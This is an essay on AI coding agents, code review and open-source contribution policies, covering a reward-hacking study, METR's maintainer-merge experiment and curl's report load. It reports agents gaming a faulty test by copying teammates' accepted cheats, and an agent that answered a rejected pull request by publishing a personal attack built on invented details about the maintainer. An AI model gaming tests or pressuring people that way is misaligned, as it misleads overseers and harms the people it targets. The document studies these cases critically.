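For Symphony, OpenAI's team had one agent write a specification from the existing software, another build a new version using only that specification, and a third compare the two versions and correct the specification. They repeated this until the version built from the specification reliably matched the original. Lopopolo told Tessl that it is easier to build something first and discuss it as a team, because working code contains many decisions that a written plan would leave open. This suits people who recognise what they want when they see it. But a specification drawn from code records the code's mistakes as requirements unless somebody catches them in that discussion.

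StrongDM decides more in advance. Its *Shift Work* separates interactive work, in which a person and an agent develop the idea together, from work that is specified fully enough for agents to finish alone. The specification can be a published technical standard with its own tests, or an existing application that the team wants to rebuild in another language. *Attractor*, StrongDM's agent for fully specified work, uses a language model to decide when to move from one stage to the next. Some versions by outside developers add points where a person must approve.

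Chauhan's instructions for other companies are less strict than McCarthy's rules. Each job begins with a packet that sets out the purpose, what the agent must leave alone and what evidence it must produce. The team can have the agent stop for approval after planning, though Chauhan prefers to let obvious work continue and make only risky work wait for a person. The agent must also be free to change nothing, because an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may invent one. The invoice shop could use the packet to forbid changes to its tax export, but only if somebody knew that the export used the same dates.

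### Why Monperrus would let agents inspect the code

Monperrus makes the general case for these arrangements. Human review made sense as an independent check on human authors, but agents can write hundreds of plausible lines containing errors that a person can't see by reading the changes. A reviewing agent can examine the whole file, its history and the test suite together, then fix a fault and run the tests again. It can do this for every change, while people have limited time. As agents catch more faults, the few that only a person would catch become less and less worth the effort of reading every change.

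The case against compulsory human review is stronger than the case for replacing it with agents. People miss subtle errors in agents' code, but that doesn't show that agents find them. Monperrus cites a benchmark on which agents solve more than 80 per cent of real programming tasks, but it counts a task as solved when the code passes the project's tests, whether or not maintainers would merge it. METR has examined whether they would. Even a few remaining faults could make dropping human review a mistake, because one leaked customer database could cost more than years of reviewers' wages.

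Monperrus would still have people approve changes that are high-risk, novel or regulated, and the paper's conclusion adds changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. By that standard, a person should probably review at least part of StrongDM's permissions software. Chauhan's preference for stopping risky work would also allow that review.

Agents would help decide what to send to people by reporting when they are uncertain. But Monperrus acknowledges that a language model may approve a fault without showing doubt. The paper suggests training reviewing agents to abstain when unsure and to give confidence estimates that match how often they are right. A team also needs fixed rules, such as a list of sensitive files, for cases where the agent is confidently wrong.

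Monperrus argues that reviewers of individual changes rarely consider the overall design, which belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews. This is his reply to the objection that only people can keep a large system coherent. OpenAI's enforced layers support his argument, but Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the structure of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years.

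### When author and reviewer miss the same fault

A second reviewer helps most when it misses different faults from the first. If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of faults and their failures are independent, only 16 per cent of faults will get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the figure stays at 40 per cent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family nearly always miss the same faults because they share training data and design. Without a separate specification, the reviewer also has to infer what the code should do from the code itself.

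At OpenAI, Codex writes and reviews the code, and it also wrote the automated checks. It can compare the code with the acceptance criteria and documented rules, but this can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

Measurements suggest that errors overlap a good deal but not completely. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model had 52.2 per cent of their combined findings in common, so repeating a review with the same model can find new faults. But this figure can't include faults that both reviews missed, which are the ones that matter here. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. Most of those tests were multiple-choice questions, so the figure may not hold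 for code review, but it suggests that using a model from a second company doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Checks that don't rely on a language model can catch some of the errors that AI judges miss. In *Beyond Blind Spots*, Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) tested four AI judges in use at IBM on 100 AI-written programs in COBOL, an old language still common in banking. The judges alone found about 45 to 63 per cent of the errors. When a conventional analysis program supplied hints about likely errors, the best combination found 74 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the result supports OpenAI's use of fixed rules and StrongDM's use of outside client libraries.

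### Directing code that nobody has read

Monperrus expects developers to become "specifiers" and "orchestrators", and agents to explain each change when it merges. People would then have to write good specifications for a system they know mainly through an agent's explanations. Lopopolo told Latent Space that he had often lost track of the state of the code. A teammate once replaced the tool Codex used to control the application, and Lopopolo kept using it without noticing.

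The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to spread knowledge of what has changed. Lopopolo's comparison with a manager of 500 engineers doesn't hold here, because that manager can ask an engineer about unfamiliar code, and Lopopolo's team may have no one who knows it. However, Lopopolo told Tessl that new engineers made the team faster within two weeks because the repository already contained their colleagues' advice. This is good evidence that people can start directing agents without knowing the code, but it doesn't show how well they will handle an unusual failure.

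Researchers call this loss of shared understanding cognitive debt. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) explains that programmers who write code themselves learn at least part of how it works, even if the code is messy, whereas AI can produce working code without anyone learning how it works. A developer quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) had accepted unreviewed features and ended up "getting lost" in their own projects. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), some teams that could no longer understand their code had agents diagnose the bugs too, which solves the immediate problem but makes the team even more dependent on agents.

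Most of this evidence is testimony. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how well people understand specific software. The practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* suggest limiting the size of pull requests and adding comprehension gates, which require developers to understand a change before it merges. Either would slow OpenAI's team considerably. It would take less time to occasionally ask engineers to predict what a planned change will affect, then compare their predictions with what happens. If the predictions got worse, the team would know that it was losing the knowledge it needs to give directions.

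### What agents learn from a teammate's accepted cheat

Each merged change can also be an example for the next agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see how cheating spreads. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected the wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass it. They were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning that wrong answer for that input.

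Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read their teammates' code and see whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

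Rejecting the cheat or warning about it helped much less than you might expect. The figures below come from three separate experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96 per cent |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68 per cent |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34 per cent |
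| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82 per cent |
| A cheat with no label and the same warning | 20 per cent |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives an agent both permission to cheat and a method. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the agent can still see code that passes the test.

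The reviewer was the same model as the agents that cheated, yet it recognised a shortcut that it might have taken itself. This also somewhat reduces the worry about shared blind spots. However, the instructions explicitly described this kind of cheating, which makes it easier to spot than a misunderstood requirement.

Vaid's result on accepted cheats applies best to code review. Codex already copies patterns from its repository, and in most of Vaid's experiments an automatic test decided what to accept, as it might in a repository with few other checks. A shortcut that passes the tests and is merged could therefore spread through later changes. The 94 per cent figure doesn't predict how often this would happen, because Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass and saw a solution to the same problem they were working on. When fresh agents received only an earlier agent's notes and a new problem,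 39 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent without that history.

The result on rejected cheats applies less well here. A rejected pull request never enters the main code, so another agent would see it only by reading closed pull requests, comments or session logs. But OpenAI's team runs agents over its logs and review comments every day to improve its instructions, so the team has some reason for caution. Symphony discards rejected work, which may help, but Vaid didn't test whether removing a cheat from view stops it from spreading.

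The experiments also give a reason to check code before the merge. A warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat than after. Most of the human review at OpenAI comes after the merge. The team can reduce the harm by deleting the bad code and any copies, which Vaid's audit note did not do. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. StrongDM's scenarios are close to hidden tests, as long as the agents can't work out what the scenarios contain from the feedback.

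## METR's experiment: would maintainers merge code that passed the tests?

A team that lets agents merge whatever passes its tests needs to know how often a person would have refused that code. METR asked open-source maintainers to review agent-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them.

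### How the maintainers judged the changes

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 were apparently the failed changes that METR used to check whether the tests rejected good code. The tests had rejected good code on only one of 27 issues, so METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any change that failed.

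The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, in private copies of their projects. They either accepted each change or requested revisions and gave a main reason. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. It did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, but they may have recognised some of the old human changes or guessed from the style that a model had written others.

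The maintainers could not run their projects' automated checks, so METR told them the changes had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents because missing tests are a common reason to reject a change.

### How the baseline changes the headline figure

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, although their own projects had merged all of them. They rated 85 per cent of these changes at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of those they refused probably needed only minor fixes. They must also have refused some of the agents' code because of strictness or chance, and METR corrects for this by dividing the agents' acceptance rate by 68 per cent.

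METR reports a gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 after it. These imply roughly the following averages per 100 issues.

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' changes that pass the tests | 58 | 58 |
| Agents' changes that maintainers would merge | 23 | 23 ÷ 0.68 = 34 |
| Gap | 35 | 24 |
| Share of passing changes that maintainers would send back | 60 per cent | 42 per cent |

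The headline of "roughly half" therefore lies between the two results, although METR presents it as the corrected one.

The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human changes, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be from 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the corrected gap between about 15 and 29 points. Dividing by that rate also assumes that maintainers reject sound code equally often whether a person or an agent wrote it.

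The corrected gap also differed between projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person judged all the Sphinx changes and another all the pytest changes, so the study can't show whether pytest is a stricter project or just had a stricter reviewer. When a team requires only one person's approval, the decision will likewise depend partly on who reviews the change.

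### A first draft, not a finished change

The comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas the human changes were finished versions that the projects had accepted. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* overstates the result, because a maintainer who requests changes may well accept the next version. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects better instructions to solve many of the remaining problems.

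In ordinary projects, an agent's change often improves before it is merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually examined 717 pull requests written by agents, including reviewers' feedback and the commits reviewers added themselves. It concludes that a pull request's outcome is not enough to judge the agent, since a successful one may have relied heavily on a person's help and a rejected one may have failed for reasons unrelated to the code.

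METR's result suggests that if tests were the only merge requirement and agents merged their first passing version, about two in five merges would contain code that a maintainer would have sent back. The result is therefore a poor estimate of how much of agents' work a team can eventually use.

The issues were also small. The original human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with 670 in the average pull request on Lopopolo's team at OpenAI. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes if the tests decided what counted as success, but about 8 minutes if the maintainers did. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are similar in length, but they suggest that a team should be wary of using test results to decide how large a change an agent may merge.

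### The faults behind the refusals

METR sorted the refusals into three main kinds. In the worst, the change didn't solve the problem or contained a bug. In the second, it solved the problem but broke something else. In the mildest, the code was poor quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

The kinds of problems in the code differed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't work properly. With Claude Opus 4, the main shift was from changes that failed the tests to changes that had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reduced those problems. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially lower in quality.

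The invoice change could fail in each of these ways and still pass a test that looks for the month in words.

| Fault | In the invoice change | Stricter test | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour | The emailed invoice is right, but the printed one still has the old date | Catches it if somebody thinks to test both | May catch it, but misses many such faults |
| Damage to other code | The tax export can't read the new date | Catches it if the tests include the export | May catch it if it looks beyond the edited file |
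| Poor quality | The author writes a second date function instead of using the shop's existing one | Catches little beyond style and size | Can compare the code with written conventions |

### How much stricter tests would catch

Stricter tests catch some of the wrong behaviour. The SWE-ABS project strengthened the benchmark's tests, partly with a language model. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.6 per cent of 14,446 changes by 39 agents failed the stronger tests after passing the original ones. The maintainers in METR's study would have sent back about 42 per cent. The two figures cover different agents and projects, but they suggest that better tests could replace some of a maintainer's vetoes, while many would still be needed.

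Stricter tests can also be wrong. SWE-ABS derives its tests from the solution that the project accepted, so a test may check for a detail that isn't in the issue. Shen and colleagues examined 55 changes that they considered wrong, and in 32 cases the issue may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked. Requiring every merge to pass such tests would block some good code because it solved the problem differently.

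Some of what reviewers ask for can be turned into tests once someone has stated it, as *SWE-Gate* (2026) does with requirements drawn from code review. In one example, the ordinary test checks that a program leaves certain extra fields out of its output, and a second test checks that software written for the old format can still read the result. Many of the agents' repairs passed the ordinary tests but failed the ones based on review. A team could do the same by adding a test whenever a person rejects a change for a reason that a program can check.

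Security repairs are harder to check with tests, because a test usually tries particular attacks, while the repair has to stop every attack of that kind. *SecProbe* (2026) set agents 353 security tasks, and experts found that 8 of the 100 repairs that passed the tests were incomplete. The true number may be higher, because the experts examined only repairs on which two AI judges' ratings differed widely. They examined 41 such repairs, including ones that had failed the tests, and judged 29 of them incomplete. A team short of reviewers could likewise have people check the changes on which its AI reviewers disagree.

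### How much an AI reviewer would catch

Shen and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers notice wrong behaviour that the ordinary tests miss. Three Claude 5.5 models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, each reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong. The reviewers could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

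All nine combinations accepted at least 45 per cent of the wrong changes. Opus accepted 67 per cent at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort, while Haiku accepted 78 per cent at low effort. Across all nine, the reviewers rejected about 9 per cent of the correct changes.

Suppose 1,000 changes pass a project's tests and 167 of them are wrong, the rate Shen and colleagues calculate for Django. If Opus reviewed them at high effort, about 75 wrong changes would still be approved and merged. That reduction is well worth about 15 cents a review, the average over 20 repeat reviews at that setting.

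The AI reviewers in this experiment worked alone and followed one general prompt. Anthropic's Code Review uses several agents and costs customers about 100 times as much per review, or more, so it may catch more. The doubt about the 32 disputed changes also applies here, because a reviewer that accepted one may have read the issue correctly. Shen and colleagues work on a tool that has an AI reviewer check every push, so they had little reason to make AI reviewers look weak.

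Poor quality may suit an AI reviewer better than wrong behaviour does, provided that people first write down what they want. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark from Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers turned their own standards into grading rules and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some rules are blockers, which a change must satisfy before the maintainer would merge it, and others only affect its score. The grading combines several methods:

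- Ordinary tests check that the change works and breaks nothing else.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the original fault.
- Limits on files and lines catch changes that stray beyond the task.
- A language model compares the code with the maintainer's written standards.

One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The program's output was correct, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed where the new function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer foresaw this problem and decided it was serious enough to block a merge. A language model can then apply that rule to every later change.

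### Faults that maintainers accept

METR's experiment looks for code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject. Maintainers also sometimes merge code that fails when it is measured. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 agent-written performance fixes that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Maintainers can't tell from the code alone how fast it will run, so measuring these fixes would have been a better way to decide which to reject than reading them.

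The tests that came with these fixes were little help, because in 17 of 28 cases they also passed on the old, slow code. That can be reasonable if a test is only meant to confirm that the program still gives the right answers, but such a test doesn't measure speed. FrontierCode's rule that new tests must fail on the old code would have exposed the problem automatically.

The changes that maintainers merge are not always good enough either. In 80 per cent of the tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. The reasons vary, but Cognition says its checks often found unusual cases that the original change handled badly. In one task, an agent found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a person confirmed it. This fits METR's finding that maintainers refused a third of the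 changes their projects had once accepted.

### What has changed with newer models

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, and no repeat of the experiment with newer models appears to have come out by November 2026. In an early analysis of the results, the blog Entropic Thoughts fitted several trends to METR's merge rates, found that a flat line worked best, and concluded that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are too few for that conclusion, and METR itself warned that its trend changed depending on which models it included. Later evidence also counts against it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's own evaluations that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that those skills are becoming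 harder to measure. But evaluations of what models can do don't show how much of their code a maintainer would merge.

The benchmark has also become less useful. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) notes that OpenAI warned of growing contamination in SWE-bench Verified, meaning models may have seen the solutions in training. Repeating the experiment on the same issues could therefore overstate how well newer models do with maintainers as well as on the tests, because the project has already accepted any solution they remember.

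FrontierCode 2.0, from October 2026, is the closest current substitute. Its tasks need larger changes than the previous version's, and it has more blockers.

| Model | Score on FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 per cent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 per cent |

The share of changes that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score, because a change that fails any blocker scores zero and one that clears them all can still lose marks for style. For Claude Opus 5.5, that means at least 45.5 per cent of attempts at deliberately hard tasks met the maintainers' conditions for a merge. Even that share is not a merge rate, because written rules stand in for the maintainers, who may object to something they never thought to write down.

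Many of the new blockers test what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. A maintainer who knows the code might remember the second bug, but tests written only from the request would miss it.

Lu and colleagues gave no score for human contributors when they introduced FrontierCode, so readers can't correct its results against a human baseline as METR corrected its own. A new study with maintainers would need that baseline and should let both agents and people revise their work after review. METR suggests comparing how long each takes to produce a finished change. The study could also help teams decide who may merge by counting the rounds of review an agent needs and the maintainer's objections that another agent could have raised first.

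## Open-source maintainers: refusing and limiting agents' contributions

METR recruited the maintainers in its study and chose the changes they judged. Most maintainers receive agents' changes without asking for them, often from strangers. They can refuse a change, but they can't adjust the agent's instructions, as Erik could with Bob, or switch the agent off. In February 2026, an agent responded to one refusal by publishing an attack on the maintainer.

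### The matplotlib dispute

Matplotlib is a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers were struggling to review a surge of low-quality code from people using coding agents, so they required a person to take part in every contribution of new code and show that they understood it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh describes what happened when he enforced that rule.

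Shambaugh had found a possible way to make the library faster. He spent longer describing and measuring the change than he would have spent making it, then left it as a "good first issue", a small task that teaches newcomers how to contribute. An agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request for the issue, and Shambaugh closed it under the policy.

The agent then looked through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. It published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of fearing competition, and presented invented details as fact. It linked to the post from the pull request, as Willison (2026) notes. The agent later apologised, but the post stayed online and the agent kept sending changes to other projects. The pull request, the post and the apology all came within a 59-hour period of continuous activity.

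Shambaugh's veto held because the agent had no merge rights and could only pressure the people who had them. But about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where somebody had linked directly to its post attacking him. Shambaugh thinks such an attack could succeed against a maintainer with something to hide.

The agent complained that Shambaugh had judged the author and not the code. That describes the policy fairly, and the policy will turn away some good changes. The maintainers later discussed this change on its merits and found the improvement too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine, so they would not have merged it anyway. That took a discussion, whereas one person could apply the policy in a moment. Shambaugh told the agent that matplotlib would adapt its policy as AI became more reliable.

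### What the operator did

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. According to their statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, they ran the agent on OpenClaw, free software for agents that work with little supervision. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, open pull requests and blog about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first.

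The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. The file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to back down when it was right, but no instruction to harm anyone.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a person was pretending to be an agent. The speed of the research and writing suggests an agent working alone. But nobody has verified the operator's account, and the operator had good reason to play down their part. Even if the account is true, the operator had told the agent to answer maintainers on its own and left it running for six days after the attack.

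Matplotlib had published its AI policy, so the operator could have read it first. Larson (2026) points out in *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* that the agent seems to have produced the attack within four days of its deployment. Another agent responded similarly when Wikipedia editors banned it, writing several blog posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

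### Written rules and how projects enforce them

Several larger projects have rules like matplotlib's, which let people use AI if a person takes responsibility for the result. The Linux kernel applies its rule through the existing Signed-off-by line, which contributors add to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line because only a human can legally certify this. The person who signs must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

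The same document requires an AI assistant to try to reproduce any non-trivial bug, write a fix, test it, and state anything it couldn't do. A person then reviews the result and decides whether to send it, since the assistant "must never send anything itself". These steps move work from the maintainer to the contributor, and maintainers may ignore a report if the contributor skips them.

In September, the Linux kernel's *coding-assistants* document also asked contributors to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by: LLM" tag. Contributors previously had to name the model, but Brauner (2026) dropped that requirement because he considered it free advertising that gave maintainers little information.

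A sign-off is only a line of text, and an agent could add one as easily as Bashi's agents submitted approvals. Sasha Levin, who pushed for the rules, promised to write them down but did not commit to enforcing them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The main benefit of a sign-off is that it gives maintainers the name of someone who has accepted responsibility. The operator of MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous at matplotlib, but would have had to sign off on a kernel change or lie about it.

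LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read everything an AI has written for them before they ask anyone to review it. They must label substantial AI use and be able to answer questions about the change. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without a person's approval, and a person must check an AI reviewer's comments before they are posted. These rules would probably exclude an AI approver like PyTorch's. LLVM exempts one bot, which maintains certain build files, and considers other exceptions case by case.

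LLVM adopted the policy after nuisance contributions made with AI increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy's main principle is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. LLVM calls contributions that fail this test "extractive". A maintainer can reply with a standard message asking the contributor to justify the change, and can label the contribution to warn other reviewers. If the contributor doesn't improve the contribution, moderators can lock the conversation.

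One of LLVM's examples of a good contribution is a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations. With such a proof, the reviewer doesn't have to work out from the code alone whether the optimisation is safe.

Some projects refuse AI-written code altogether. The small emulator project felix86 has a policy, *Generative AI*, that bans AI from code, commit messages, art, technical discussions and engineering decisions. The project is concerned that models may reproduce copyrighted work and that EU law gives no copyright protection to fully AI-generated content. It also values human creativity and learning.

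The scientific project silx and the Python programming language fall between these positions. silx's *Policy on generative AI*, which follows NumPy's, bans fully autonomous pull requests and asks people not to use AI to talk to reviewers. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* let maintainers close unproductive pull requests, whether or not AI was used.

| Project | What the contributor must do | How the project can enforce it |
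|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Review the code and sign off personally | Ignore unverified reports and refuse changes without a valid sign-off |
| LLVM | Read and understand the change, and label substantial AI use | Ask for a justification, then lock the conversation |
| silx | Disclose AI use and explain the code if asked | Ask questions that test the contributor's understanding |
| Python | Review AI output before submitting it | Close the pull request and block repeat offenders |
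| felix86 | Use no generative AI | Refuse the code, warn the contributor, then ban them |

A ban is easy to enforce when contributors admit to using AI, but otherwise maintainers have to detect it. Codex's commits rarely carry a mark of the agent, so a ban mostly relies on contributors' honesty. LLVM and Python have an easier task because their maintainers can reject a poor contribution without proving who or what wrote it.

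Agents also have to read a project's rules to follow them. In the compliance tests mentioned in Bashi's case, agents rarely opened the policy file, and they complied better with rules that required extra steps than with rules that told them not to do something. An unsupervised agent is therefore more likely to follow the kernel's instructions to test a fix than LLVM's ban on using AI for "good first issues".

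### Why the maintainer pays for the review

Suppose the invoice shop wants its dates to show the month in words, and it gets its date function from an open-source library. An agent could add that option within minutes and send the change to the library. A volunteer maintainer would then have to check that it worked in other languages and didn't break programs that relied on the old format, and might have to support it for years.

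Maintainers used to benefit from reviewing weak contributions because teaching a newcomer could eventually produce another maintainer. The LLVM project explains that they would often review any change because sending one suggested that the author might stay with the project. Shambaugh calls that teaching effort wasted on an agent, which may never return. A person who uses an agent can still learn, but LLVM warns that simply passing a reviewer's comments to the model teaches that person nothing.

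### What happened to curl's security reports

The best figures on this burden come from curl, a data-transfer tool and library with perhaps 30 billion installations. They mostly concern reports of security vulnerabilities, which rarely include a fix. But like pull requests, these reports are work that maintainers have to judge and that somebody else may have produced with little effort.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full-time, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by early July 2025 about a fifth of the vulnerability reports curl had received that year were "AI slop", and only about 5 per cent had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. One typical false report cited a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. In February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

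By April, curl had stopped receiving slop, but *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported twice as many submissions as in 2025. Between 15 and 16 per cent of submissions now described confirmed vulnerabilities. More than two dozen other projects reported the same trend in an informal poll, so the end of curl's rewards can't fully explain it. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day.

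These figures imply roughly the following weekly workload.

| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Other reports | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The vulnerability reports sent to curl became three times as accurate, but the number that didn't describe a vulnerability also tripled. More of those now described ordinary bugs, which were worth fixing, but someone had to separate them from the vulnerabilities. Users also benefited, because curl went from confirming about one vulnerability every ten weeks to about one a week.

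Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that a first assessment of a report can take from hours to several days and usually involves several members of curl's seven-person security team. Better reports take longer to assess, according to the slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a fault. If that holds for other projects, the kernel's requirement for a way to reproduce the fault probably saves maintainers more time than its requirement for a fix.

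Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026 that about ten reports a day had arrived over an October weekend and the following days. Even at two hours each, they would take 20 hours of work a day.

### Pausing, limiting and sharing the work

Some critics of AI advised curl to ignore these AI-assisted reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that doing so would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the project's first high-severity one since 2023 (Stenberg, 2026). Almost every report now involves AI, so ignoring them would probably have left many of these vulnerabilities unfixed.

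Curl refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg writes that the maintainers felt relief almost immediately and had time for waiting pull requests, neglected code and a holiday. No emergency arose. The maintainers feared a backlog when they reopened, but according to the weekly letter of 8 August, only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a confirmed vulnerability.

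The pause helped the maintainers, but whether it harmed users is harder to judge. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The high-severity flaw led curl to bring its October release forward by a few weeks. If somebody had tried to report that flaw in early July, the team might not have seen it for a month.

Curl has since adopted two measures that it can keep in place all year. One, introduced in October, limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg blamed a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, and he suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced. The limit applies to everyone, so the maintainers don't have to work out who used AI.

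Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can help assess it. However, a reporter may underestimate a serious flaw and reveal it before curl has a fix.

Curl's maintainers use AI reviewers themselves. They also enrolled in a separate scan by Anthropic, which checks important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November, Anthropic sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 of them rated low severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) notes that other people would probably have found and reported the same problems separately. Anthropic included a way to reproduce each claimed vulnerability and suggested patches for many, but the maintainers still had to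 assess all 45 claims, about as many as curl received in five months in early 2025.

### AutoGPT: letting agents in through strict checks

Maintainers can also make the agents do more of the work. In September 2026, GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* described how AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, handles contributions from agents. In May, the project had around 150 open pull requests, many written by agents. Nicholas Tindle, a founding engineer, welcomes the work as "somebody else paying for your compute".

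AutoGPT first tried better documentation, but agents didn't read it. It then put instructions in files beside the code, which agents load as they work, and added several requirements:

- **Template:** every pull request must follow a set format. The team threatened to close any that didn't, and agents complied before it had to turn on the automatic closing.
- **Test plan:** the form asks for one in words that lead the agent to load further instructions, start the application and try the change.
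- **Required checks:** the tests must run at least 80 per cent of the backend code. If they don't, the agent sees that it can't merge and writes more tests.
- **Review comments:** before marking a comment as resolved, the agent must link to the commit that fixed the problem.
- **Contributor agreement:** somebody must sign it through a web browser, which agents find difficult. The team closes the pull request if nobody has signed after a week.

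Most of these rules require agents to take an extra step rather than hold back, which may be why agents follow them. The rules also spare maintainers from having to find basic faults. Tindle says AutoGPT now almost never receives a change that doesn't work.

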